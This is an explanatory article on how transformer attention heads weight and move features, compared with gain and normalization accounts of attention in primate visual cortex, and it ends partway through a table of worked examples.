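# How attention heads in transformers select and amplify task-relevant features

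## What an attention head computes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each item. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and the GPT, Gemini and Claude language models use versions of it. Attention heads are the components that move information from one item to another. What they move depends on the prompt, so they draw on different words when a user asks about an object's colour than when the user asks about its size.

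Neuroscientists attribute much of selective attention in the brain to gain, which multiplies the responses of neurons that carry relevant information. Researchers disagree about whether attention heads do something comparable, but they agree on the arithmetic a head performs.

### Tokens, the residual stream and features

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's starting vector, called an embedding, in a learned table, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about money. The basic attention calculation ignores word order, so the model also needs a record of each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding to encode the position; other designs build position into the attention calculation itself.

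The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small transformers from the AI company Anthropic, calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which combine information from several positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both "read" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and "write" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

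Researchers describe the contents of the stream in terms of features, which are directions in the stream that each stand for a recognisable property, such as "first name" or "red". A feature's strength is how far the stream extends along that direction. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that for a gradable property like redness, a stronger feature may well indicate a redder object, but for a particular thing like the Golden Gate Bridge, strength is closer to how much the text makes the bridge salient for predicting the next token.

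A stream with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and models appear to use far more features than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the features' directions overlap slightly and the interference stays manageable because few features are active at once. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn. If the hypothesis is right, strengthening one feature will slightly disturb others.

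### One head, step by step

A model should continue the prompt "The ball is red and the cube is blue. The colour of the ball is" with "red". We consider a single head operating at the last position, *i*, and use *j* for any position it can read from. The residual streams at these positions are x_i and x_j.

The head makes three linear readings of the stream, each with its own learned matrix:

- the query, q_i = x_i W_Q, at the position that will receive information
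- the key, k_j = x_j W_K, at every position that might supply it
- the value, v_j = x_j W_V, which is the content that position *j* will contribute

A head's query, key and value vectors are much shorter than the residual stream vector. In the original transformer, they each had 64 dimensions, while the stream had 512.

The head next computes an attention score for each key by taking its dot product with the query, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The score is large and positive when the query and key are long and point in similar directions.

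Vaswani and colleagues then divide every score by √d, where d is the number of dimensions in the key. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 dimensions a typical score has a magnitude of about 8. When scores are that large, the next step gives one position nearly all the weight, and the gradients used in training almost vanish. Dividing by √64 brings the typical magnitude back to about 1.

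The next step, softmax, converts the scores into attention weights. It raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total over all positions. The weights are therefore positive and sum to 1. Finally the head multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results together, and uses a fourth matrix, W_O, to turn the sum into a vector of the stream's full length. In symbols:

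a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

output at i = (Σ_j a_ij v_j) W_O

The model adds this output to the stream at position *i*. The streams at the other positions stay as they were.

Suppose that only three positions in the example matter, "red", "blue" and the opening "The", and that their scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0.

| | "red" | "blue" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
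| *e* to the power of the score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weight if the score of "red" rises to 3 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Weight if all three scores double | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Raising the score of "red" by 1 cuts the weights of "blue" and "The" by more than half, although their own scores have not changed. The ratio between those two weights stays the same. Adding 1 to a score multiplies its exponential by 2.72, but the weight of "red" grows only by a factor of about 1.27, because the total in the denominator grows as well. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change the weights, since they depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling all three scores would concentrate the weights on the token with the highest score.

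Suppose the value at "red" contains 10 units of a "red" feature, the value at "blue" contains 10 units of a "blue" feature, and the value at "The" is close to zero. With the original scores, the weighted sum contains about 6.7 units of the "red" feature and 2.4 of the "blue" feature. With the higher score for "red", these amounts become about 8.4 and 1.1.

Attention weights alone don't reliably show how much information a head moves. The weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to some token even when no key matches its query. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often use a token as a resting position in that case, typically one with a very small value vector. A weight of 0.9 on such a token moves almost no information, so they preferred to plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando,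 Sarti and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of what a model does.

Models that generate text must also stop each position from reading later ones, since the later tokens do not exist yet during generation. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. This causal masking limits how a task can affect the input. If the question in the example changes from "ball" to "cube", the streams at "red" and "blue" remain identical in every layer, because those positions come before the changed word. Their keys and values also remain identical, so any change in their scores must come from the query at the last position. If the question had come first, the positions of "red" and "blue" could have read it, and the model could have altered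 the features stored there.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four matrices of a head work in two pairs. Writing out the score gives x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places, so the query and key matrices only ever act through their product. The same holds for the value and output matrices:

score = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ, where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

output at i = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV, where W_OV = W_V W_O

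Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. To show that one can study the circuits separately, they propose running a model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the streams it reads, so doubling a feature at the source doubles the corresponding output.

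The split also limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues found heads in a one-layer model that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit made "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit made attention to "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". These heads could not link "mind" to "in" alone, so they also raised the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

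Researchers have had more success with the OV side. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They froze the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested, and found paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters of the answer. "National" seemed to have hardly any influence. They suspect that it mattered mainly by changing where heads attended, which their method leaves out by design because it traces only the information heads move between positions.

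Later work studies how features determine where a head attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by the features that interact in queries and keys. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional features that a model writes into tokens and that cause heads to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses the fact that an attention score is linear in the query. If a query is the sum of a "colour" part and a "ball" part, the score is the sum of what each part contributes, and a researcher can measure how much of the score the known features leave unexplained. Attention weights don't add up this way because they are computed with a softmax, so the method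 decomposes scores rather than weights.

### Several heads and several layers

A head has only one set of attention weights per receiving position, so a head that serves two purposes at once can only average them. Vaswani and colleagues therefore gave each layer eight heads, which run in parallel with separate matrices. They described the heads' results as one long vector that passes through a shared output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each head adding its own output to the stream independently. In the models they discuss, a head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, and two heads that use separate parts of the stream barely affect each other.

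A head in a later layer can read what an earlier head wrote, because the earlier output is still part of the sum. Suppose one early head copies "ball" from the question to the last position, and another copies "ball" from the start of the prompt to the position of "red". A later head could then form a query containing "ball" at the last position, match it with a key containing "ball" at "red", and move "red" to where the model needs it. Real models need not solve the prompt this way, but in this example earlier heads shape both the query and the key of a later one. An earlier head can also shape the value, which changes what the later head moves but not its attention weights. In the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, the important effect was on the key, and it produced induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Those models had no MLPs, which make up about two thirds of the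 parameters in a standard transformer, so they are weak evidence for claims about large models.

A head in layer 3 reads every position as it stands on entry to layer 3, so it can't use what the model works out at those positions in later layers. A layer can erase information from the stream by adding its negative, although Beckmann and Queloz write that a layer only adds to the stream without erasing anything. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase information this way.

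Layer normalization also affects the strength of the features a head receives. Modern transformers apply it before each set of heads and each MLP. As Ferrando and colleagues describe it, the model subtracts the mean of the numbers in the stream, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each dimension. Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. In both cases the head receives relative strengths, so doubling the entire stream barely changes what the head reads, and writing a large new feature into the stream makes every other feature somewhat weaker in the head's input.

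### Tools for finding out what a head does

In ablation, researchers remove a component's output, or replace it with an average, and measure how the model's predictions change. A large change shows that the prediction depended on the component, but a small one is harder to interpret because another head may do the same job.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. A researcher might run the example prompt once about the ball and once about the cube, then insert one head's output from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "red" instead of "blue", that output carried information that determines which of the two answers the model gives.

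Steering adds or subtracts a feature direction while the model runs. In an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Anthropic researchers fixed a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive the output, though at a strength that ordinary text never produces.

Sparse autoencoders are a common source of feature directions. They are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers then label each feature by examining the texts that activate it most. The reliability of sparse autoencoders is disputed. Beckmann and Queloz list cases in which the autoencoders split one feature into several, fail on new data or pick up statistical artefacts.

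### Multiplying, copying or something else

Vaswani and colleagues defined attention as a weighted sum of values, with weights that come from comparing a query with keys. The name suggests a comparison with psychology. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, opens with the human ability to focus on relevant stimuli and filter out distractions. But the definition does not depend on the name, and the shared word "attention" does not show whether heads and brains select information in the same way.

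The arithmetic also leaves open whether the model multiplies the information that a prompt makes relevant, copies it to where it is needed, or handles it in some third way. In the example, the attention weight multiplies the value at "red" without changing its direction, which resembles gain. The head also places "red" at a position that did not contain it before, which resembles copying. The weight depends on a match between two vectors and on the scores of all the other positions, which may be a reason to reject both descriptions.

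## Gain accounts of selective attention in the brain

Neuroscientists have worked out fairly exactly what it means for attention to multiply a response, mostly by recording single neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Each of these neurons responds only to stimuli in one region of the visual field, its receptive field. Many neurons in area V4 respond most strongly to edges or stripes at a particular orientation, and neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction. A tuning curve plots a neuron's firing rate against orientation or direction. Its peak marks the neuron's preferred stimulus, and its width shows how selective the neuron is.

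### What attention does to a tuning curve

Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for its preferred orientation, 10 times for one 30° away and twice for one at right angles to it. Attention could raise the neuron's response in at least three ways.

| | Preferred | 30° away | 90° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Increased by 5 | 25 | 15 | 7 |
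| Sharpened | 30 | 10 | 1 |

Only multiplication is gain in the strict sense. It scales every response on the tuning curve by the same factor, so the preferred orientation still evokes ten times the response of the orthogonal one. Adding a constant lowers that ratio to about 3.6, so the neuron distinguishes orientations less clearly, while sharpening the curve raises the ratio to 30.

*The Normalization Model of Attention* (Reynolds and Heeger, 2009) describes in detail the classic test, which McAdams and Maunsell (1999) ran in V4. A monkey saw a grating (a striped pattern) inside the recorded neuron's receptive field and a coloured blob on the other side of the visual field. On some trials the monkey reported whether two successive gratings had the same orientation or differed by 90°, and on others whether successive blobs differed in colour. The grating's orientation varied across trials,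 so the researchers could measure one tuning curve for attended gratings and another for ignored ones. Attention made the curve taller but did not change its width.

Treue and Martinez-Trujillo (1999) found the same scaling of direction tuning in MT. They also put two moving stimuli inside one neuron's receptive field. The first moved opposite to the neuron's preferred direction, and the second varied in direction. The neuron fired less when the monkey attended to the first stimulus than when the monkey attended to the fixation point. It fired more than in the fixation condition when the monkey attended to the second stimulus, especially when that stimulus moved in the preferred direction.

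These effects are often modest. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, cite an average rise of 7% in MT when a monkey switches from neutral attention to attending to a neuron's preferred direction, and a similar fall for the non-preferred direction. Doostani, Hossein-Zadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Modulates Human Visual Responses to Objects by Tuning Sharpening*, put the typical enhancement at about 30%, but compare attended stimuli with ignored ones, which is a bigger contrast than attended with neutral.

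### Feature similarity and biased competition

The V4 experiment varied spatial attention, which favours a location. Feature-based attention favours a property, such as upward motion, wherever it appears. To isolate it, Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2004) showed a monkey two stimuli whose directions of motion always matched, one inside a neuron's receptive field and one on the opposite side. Although the monkey never attended to the stimulus inside the receptive field, attending to the distant one raised the response when both moved in the neuron's preferred direction and lowered it when both moved the opposite way.

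In Treue and Martinez-Trujillo's feature-similarity gain model, each neuron's response is multiplied by a gain factor that depends on how well the neuron's preferences match what the animal is attending to. The factor is above 1 for a good match and below 1 for a poor one. The model treats location as another feature, so spatial attention is a special case.

Biased competition, which Desimone and Duncan proposed in 1995, builds on how neurons respond when several stimuli share a receptive field. When a neuron's preferred stimulus appears next to a non-preferred one, the neuron usually responds at a level between its responses to each alone. Attention to one stimulus moves the response towards the level that stimulus would produce alone. Moran and Desimone, who reported the effect in 1985, suggested that the receptive field shrinks around the attended stimulus. A single change in the neuron's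 sensitivity can't produce this pattern, because the neuron becomes more responsive to one part of its receptive field and less responsive to another.

Lee and Maunsell (2009) write in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* that both models are consistent with the data, but that neither specifies the mechanism by which attention achieves its effects.

### The normalization model

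Reynolds and Heeger combined the two ideas in one equation. Leaving aside a threshold below which the neuron does not fire, a neuron's response is

R = A·E / (S + σ)

E is the stimulus drive, the response the stimulus would produce without suppression or attention. A is the attention field, which assigns a multiplier to every neuron according to its preferred location and feature. In the simplest case, the multiplier is 1 for most neurons and greater than 1 for those that match the target. S is the suppressive drive, the average of A·E over a broad pool of neurons, including many with other preferences. σ is a constant that keeps the response finite when nothing is visible and sets how strong a stimulus must be to produce half the maximum response.

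Attention multiplies the drive before the pool averages it, so it strengthens both the neuron's own input and the suppression that the neuron and its neighbours receive. Softmax likewise divides each term by a total that includes that term.

In a small example, one group of neurons prefers upward motion and another prefers downward motion. Each stimulus drives the group that prefers it with strength 10 and doesn't drive the other group. S is the average over the two groups, σ is 1, and attention doubles the matching group's drive.

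| Stimuli | Attention | A·E, "up" group | A·E, "down" group | S | Response of an "up" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up only | elsewhere | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Up only | up | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20/11 = 1.82 |
| Up and down | elsewhere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Up and down | up | 20 | 10 | 15 | 20/16 = 1.25 |
| Up and down | down | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10/16 = 0.63 |

Adding the downward stimulus cuts the "up" neuron's response from 1.67 to 0.91, although that stimulus does not drive the neuron. With only one stimulus, doubling the drive raises the response by just 9%, because the suppression nearly doubles too. With two stimuli, moving attention from down to up doubles the response. Attending to the downward stimulus lowers the "up" neuron's response by about 31%. No multiplier in the example is below 1, so this suppression comes entirely from the division.

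Reynolds and Heeger apply the gain before normalization. They contrast their model with one that Boynton proposed in 2005, which applied the gain afterward and so needed multipliers below 1 to reduce the responses of neurons whose preferences didn't match what was attended.

### Contrast gain and response gain

The same equation can produce two patterns that experimenters had treated as competing descriptions of how attention changes a neuron's response to stimuli of different contrast. Contrast is the difference between a stimulus's light and dark parts. With contrast gain, the neuron responds as if the stimulus had higher contrast. This increases the response most at low or moderate contrast and very little once the response has levelled off. Response gain multiplies the response by the same factor at every contrast.

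For a single stimulus of contrast *c*, the model reduces to r = αc / (c + σ), where α is the maximum response. Suppose the stimulus is small and attention covers a much larger area. Attention then multiplies everything in the pool by the same factor *g*:

r = α·gc / (gc + σ) = αc / (c + σ/g)

The only effect is to divide σ by *g*, which is pure contrast gain. If the stimulus is large and attention covers only its centre, the pool also contains drive from the unattended surroundings, and attention does not multiply that part. Reynolds and Heeger approximate this case as

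r = α·gc / (gc + βc + σ)

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the surroundings. The table works through both cases with α = 1, σ = 20, *g* = 2 and β = 0.8.

| | Response at 5% contrast | Response at 100% contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Small stimulus, broad attention | 0.20 → 0.33 (+67%) | 0.83 → 0.91 (+9%) |
| Large stimulus, narrow attention | 0.17 → 0.29 (+71%) | 0.50 → 0.67 (+33%) |

At high contrast, the effects of broad attention nearly cancel out. Narrow attention still has a sizeable effect, but with these numbers it is a mixture rather than pure response gain, which would give the same percentage in both columns.

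Recordings from V4 show both kinds of result. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone (2000) recorded from 39 neurons and found that attention had large effects at intermediate contrasts but only modest ones at high contrast. Williford and Maunsell (2006) found that attention increased responses by about 80% at low contrast and about 20% at high contrast, which fits neither pure pattern. Reynolds and Heeger point out that the earlier study used small stimuli, while the later one used gratings that filled the receptive field. They also speculate that the monkeys in the later study attended more narrowly because they had to make an accurate eye movement to the target.

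This explanation is reasonable, but Reynolds and Heeger found it after seeing the data. They adjusted their simulations to resemble the results, partly by adding baseline activity, and neither experiment measured how widely the monkeys attended. A model whose attention field can be freely adjusted can fit many different results. Its riskier prediction is that the pattern should shift from contrast gain to response gain as an experimenter changes the sizes of the stimulus and the attended area.

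### Attention through normalization alone

Lee and Maunsell's version removes the multiplier from the neuron's own input. In their model, the response to two stimuli is a weighted average of the inputs they provide. Leaving out an exponent,

R = (N₁I₁ + N₂I₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the direct inputs, and N₁ and N₂ are the normalization terms, which range from 0 to 1 and grow with each stimulus's contrast. Attention can raise the normalization term of the attended stimulus but leaves the direct inputs unchanged. Suppose the inputs are 60 and 0 and both terms are 0.5, which gives a response of 30. Raising the first term to 0.75 increases the response to 36, and raising the second instead reduces it to 24. If contrast has already raised both terms to 1, attention cannot raise either further, and the response stays at 30.

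So neurons that show little normalization should also show little effect of attention. Lee and Maunsell tested this with 25 MT neurons recorded from a monkey. They measured each neuron's responses when the monkey switched attention between two stimuli, and again when attention stayed elsewhere and the relative contrast of the stimuli changed. With four free parameters per neuron and 30 data points, the model explained a median of 95% of the variance in the mean responses. The two kinds of modulation were also correlated across neurons, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires.

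The correlation is hard to explain if attention simply scales a neuron's inputs. In the two-group example above, moving attention from down to up doubles the response whatever the value of σ, so it's unclear why weakly normalizing neurons would show weak attention effects. Lee and Maunsell's model, however, can't reproduce the changes in spontaneous firing that many experiments have found.

Brain imaging in people also connects attention to normalization. Bloem and Ling (2019), in *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex*, scanned six people with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They overlaid pairs of striped patterns and found that patterns with the same orientation suppressed each other more than patterns at right angles. This means that suppression depends partly on features, whereas Reynolds and Heeger had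 assumed it was largely nonspecific. Voxels with a larger difference in suppression also tended to show larger effects of attention, most clearly in areas V1 and V3, which is consistent with a link between normalization and attention. *Multiplexed BOLD oscillations reveal the interplay of normalization and attention* also used imaging, and examined sites that encode several competing inputs at once. Responses at these sites fell when people ignored the stimuli and rose when they attended to them, in line with the normalization model.

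None of these equations specifies where the attention signal comes from. In primates, one source is the frontal eye field, a region that helps to plan eye movements. *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention* reviews evidence that this region projects directly to visual cortex and contributes to the changes that attention causes there. The neurons that send these projections keep firing while a monkey remembers a location, so they can maintain a goal after the cue disappears. The goal signal is therefore physically separate from the visual responses it modifies.

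### Gain in artificial networks

Recordings can show that gain accompanies better performance, but they can't easily show that gain causes it. Lindsay and Miller tested for a causal effect in VGG-16, a convolutional network, which is an image classifier whose layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture. They gave it deliberately confusing images, either two photographs overlaid or four in a grid, and had it judge whether a particular kind of object was present. Without attention, it was right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids, compared with 50% for guessing.

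Lindsay and Miller then applied feature-similarity gain by measuring each filter's preference for each category and scaling its output up or down according to its preference for the target category. At the last of the 13 convolutional layers, this raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid images and 22.8 on grids. These are best-case figures, because Lindsay and Miller chose the most effective strength for each category. At high strengths, the network produced more false positives. Near the best setting, the gain changed activity by 28.5% on average, compared with the 7% they cite for brain area MT.

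Increasing the gain of the filters that respond most to a target category helped much less in earlier layers than in later ones. Lindsay and Miller traced this to a mismatch between a filter's preference, meaning the categories it responds to most, and its influence on the network's answer. They measured influence by calculating whether more activity in a filter would make the network more or less likely to report a category. The correlation between influence and preference was only about 0.2 in early layers and rose to about 0.5 in late ones. Some filters that strongly preferred a category made the network less likely to report it. In the middle layers, setting the gain by influence worked better than setting it by preference.

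In *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019) let a network learn its own modulation. A cue specified one of up to 500 objects (handwritten digits and pixel-scrambled versions of them), and the network reported whether that object was in the image. The cue could change each unit's gain and its bias, a constant added to its input. Switching off the gain modulation after training reduced performance by 43.0%, while switching off the bias modulation reduced it by only 3.9%.

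In a follow-up, Thorat and colleagues retrained one version of the network with only one kind of modulation available. It reached 94.8% with gain alone and 90.9% with bias alone, compared with 94.7% with both, so the task did not require gain. The ablation showed that the trained networks had come to rely on gain when both kinds were available, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, multiplication has larger effects on the gradients during training.

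In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) compared multiplication with another way of bringing in the task. They trained small networks on tasks that combined a relevant property, such as colour or shape, with a finger to respond with. In one design, a signal derived from the task cue multiplied the stimulus features. A second design joined the features into a longer vector and left later layers to combine them. A third was a multilayer perceptron with no attention layers.

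The networks learned one set of tasks, then a second set, and were then tested on the first set again. In the smallest environment, the multiplicative network still got 88.5% of trials right, the plain network 67.8% and the concatenating network 50.2%. The advantage on new tasks depended more on how many tasks the networks had trained on. After training on three of the nine tasks in a larger environment, every design scored about 25% or less on new combinations. After training on six, the plain network scored 49.2%, while the networks with attention scored between 66.3% and 94.7%. Multiplication seems to help a network retain old tasks as it learns new ones, but it didn't help with new combinations until training covered enough tasks. Unlike attention heads, the multiplicative gates only rescale features and don't move them between positions.

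### Gain or sharpening

Spitzer, Desimone and Moran (1988) gave monkeys an easy and a difficult orientation task and found that V4 neurons responded more strongly and had narrower tuning curves in the difficult task. McAdams and Maunsell noted that this conflicted with their own finding that attention leaves the width of the tuning curve unchanged.

Reynolds and Heeger attribute the difference to what the animals attended to. If an animal attends to a location without favouring any orientation, attention multiplies the whole tuning curve by the same factor and makes it taller. If the animal attends to a feature, the curve can become narrower without any neuron changing its preferences. In the 2004 MT experiment, the attended direction always matched the direction of the stimulus in the receptive field, so it changed from one point on the curve to the next. Each point therefore had its own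 multiplier, which was largest at the neuron's preferred direction. This makes the curve look sharper, even though attending to any one direction only multiplied the responses.

The same issue affects Doostani and colleagues' more recent evidence for sharpening. They scanned 17 people who attended to one of two overlaid objects, drawn from bodies, cats, cars and houses. In the higher visual areas, shifting attention between the objects changed responses more when the two evoked dissimilar activity, such as a body and a house, than when they evoked similar activity, such as a body and a cat. In simulations, sharpening predicted this relationship but response gain did not.

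But their response-gain model multiplied a neuron's response by the same factor whichever object the person attended to. In their sharpening model, the increase depended on how strongly the neuron preferred the attended object, which is close to feature-similarity gain. The result therefore counts against a single factor for all targets but is less informative about gain that depends on the target. The journal eLife's assessment called the evidence "incomplete", citing features of the design, the model and some of the analysis.

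### Amplification or selection

Fazekas and Nanay, in *Attention is Amplification, not Selection*, argue that attention amplifies signals in the brain, and that normalization may then select among the amplified signals. They reject the common description of attention among philosophers and psychologists as selection, in which attention lets some information through and holds the rest back because the brain can't process everything. When two stimuli fall in the same neuron's receptive field, raising the contrast of one moves the neuron's response towards that stimulus, even while the animal attends elsewhere, so normalization can select between stimuli without attention. Attention has a similar effect while the stimulus stays the same, by amplifying the input to normalization.

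In some cases, attention changes how something looks without apparently selecting one thing over another. In one experiment, people who attended to a patch with 22% contrast saw it as equal to an unattended patch with 28%. In another, attention made a gap of 0.20° look like one of 0.23°.

Attention amplifies some signals and leaves others alone, but Fazekas and Nanay attribute this selectivity to the system that directs attention, much as a person chooses where to hold a magnifying glass. This argument works only for someone willing to separate attention from its control. Fazekas and Nanay describe what people usually call attention as two steps, allocation followed by amplification, and they accept that allocation is often selective. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which step to call attention.

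Wayne Wu (2017) instead identifies attention with the output of normalization in the same model, which supports his view that attention is selection for action. Fazekas and Nanay object that normalization produces its output even when nobody is attending. But their own position depends heavily on Reynolds and Heeger's version of the model. In Lee and Maunsell's version, attention changes only the weights that determine how much each input counts and never amplifies the direct input. This looks much more like selection.

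Another objection is that amplification is too common to be attention, since a musical amplifier also amplifies. Fazekas and Nanay reply that amplifying the input to normalization is only what all instances of attention share, and that the rest of the brain's machinery must also be present. By that standard, finding gain in another system would not be enough to show that it attends.

### Signatures of a gain mechanism

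The experiments and models suggest several properties to look for in a system that might use gain. The first two follow from the definition of gain. The others come from particular accounts of how the brain uses it, and a mechanism could lack some of them and still apply gain.

- With the task held fixed, one factor multiplies a unit's responses to all inputs. An added constant changes their proportions, and so does sharpening.
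- The strengthened signal was already present in the unit. Multiplying zero gives zero, so a signal that appears where there was none must have come from somewhere else.
- The factor depends on how well the unit's preferences match the target, and it may fall below 1 when they conflict.
- The factor changes with the task while the stimulus stays the same, and an identifiable signal, separate from the stimulus, carries the task.
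- Strengthening one response weakens its competitors, and attention has a larger effect when competitors are present. Both are signs of normalization.
- Attention acts like a stronger stimulus, with little effect on responses that have already levelled off, unless it covers only a small part of the pool.
- Changing the factor changes behaviour by degrees. A moderate increase should help the system find the target, too large an increase should produce false alarms, and reversing the factor should hurt performance. Removing it altogether is a weaker test, because a system can depend on gain for a task that it could have learned to do without it.

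## The case that attention heads apply gain

The simplest reason to think that attention heads apply gain is that they multiply each value by an attention weight. *Tutorial 3*, a Neuromatch Academy lesson by Medepalli, Singh and colleagues, describes multiplication as the essence of attention in both brains and machines and uses "gains" as another name for attention weights. In its example, a model that judges film reviews should give high weights to "amazing" and "awful" and low weights to "the" and "if".

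Multiplication alone is weak evidence that attention heads apply gain, because ordinary network layers also multiply their inputs by weights. Unlike ordinary weights, attention weights change with the input or with some other signal, according to the tutorial. The way a task changes these weights is stronger evidence for gain. Under softmax, whatever the task adds to a score becomes a multiplier, and the head then divides by a total that includes the competing inputs. The normalization model of attention in visual cortex has the same two steps.

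### From an added score to a multiplier

Suppose a head's query is the sum of a part that depends on the task and a part that does not. Scores are linear in the query, so the score of each position *j* is also a sum, of a content term c_j and a task term t_j. Softmax raises *e* to the power of this sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

a_j = exp(c_j)·exp(t_j) / Σ_k exp(c_k)·exp(t_k)

Writing E_j for exp(c_j) and A_j for exp(t_j) gives

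a_j = A_j·E_j / Σ_k A_k·E_k

In Reynolds and Heeger's normalization model, a neuron's response is A·E / (S + σ), where S is the average of A·E over a pool of neurons. Neither they nor Vaswani and colleagues compare this formula with the transformer attention formula, so the comparison below is a derivation, not a published finding about trained models.

| Normalization model | Softmax attention |
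|---|---|
| E, the drive from the stimulus | exp(c_j), the match between position *j* and the task-independent part of the query |
| A, the attention field | exp(t_j), the match between position *j* and the task part of the query |
| S, the average of A·E over a pool of neurons | the total of A·E over all positions the head can read |
| σ, a constant | no counterpart |
| R, the response of a neuron | a_j, the attention weight of a position |

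Using a total instead of an average only rescales every weight by the same amount. The task factor also behaves much like the multiplier in the feature-similarity gain model. It is above 1 when a key points in a similar direction to the task part of the query, and below 1 when they point in opposing directions. As in Reynolds and Heeger's model, the multiplication comes before the division.

Softmax is arguably closer to cortical normalization than a transformer's normalization layers are. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), a primer, notes that normalization methods in machine learning usually subtract the mean input of a pool, whereas divisive normalization divides by the pool's activity. Layer normalization also divides, by the standard deviation, so the difference is one of degree.

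In the earlier example, "red", "blue" and "The" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the question changes from the ball to the cube, adding 1 to the score of "blue". The odds of "blue", meaning its weight divided by the combined weight of the other two tokens, rise by a factor of 2.72, from 0.32 to 0.88. Its weight rises by a factor of only about 1.9, from 0.245 to 0.468. The weight of "red" falls from 0.665 to 0.468, and that of "The" falls from 0.090 to 0.063.

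The resemblance goes further when the task favours a single position. Let *g* be that position's multiplier and C the combined exponentials of all the other positions. Then

a = g·E / (g·E + C) = E / (E + C/g)

This has the same form as the equation for contrast gain, with C in place of σ. A multiplier of 2.72 raises a weight of 0.05 by a factor of 2.5, to 0.125, but raises a weight of 0.9 only to 0.96. Neurons show the same pattern under contrast gain.

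The algebra is exact, but softmax turns any addition to a score into a multiplier, whether or not the addition has anything to do with a task. The formula is also symmetrical, so one could equally call the content term a gain on the task term. In the normalization model, A comes from the animal's goal and E from the stimulus, whereas in a head both terms come from comparing parts of one query with the same key. The split is also only approximate in a real model. Adding task information to the stream changes the scale that layer normalization divides by, which slightly alters the content term, and an earlier MLP may have mixed the task and the content in a way that no sum can separate.

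### Three places for a multiplier

Researchers who say that a head "turns up" some information may mean different things, because a multiplier can act on one key's score, on the query or on the head's output. The table doubles each of these in turn, again with 10 units of the "red" feature in the value at "red" and 10 units of the "blue" feature in the value at "blue". The figures are worked examples, not measurements.

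| What doubles | Weight of "red" | Weight of "blue" | "Red" written | "Blue" written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.24 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| The exponential of the "blue" score | 0.53 | 0.39 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| The length of the query | 0.87 | 0.12 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
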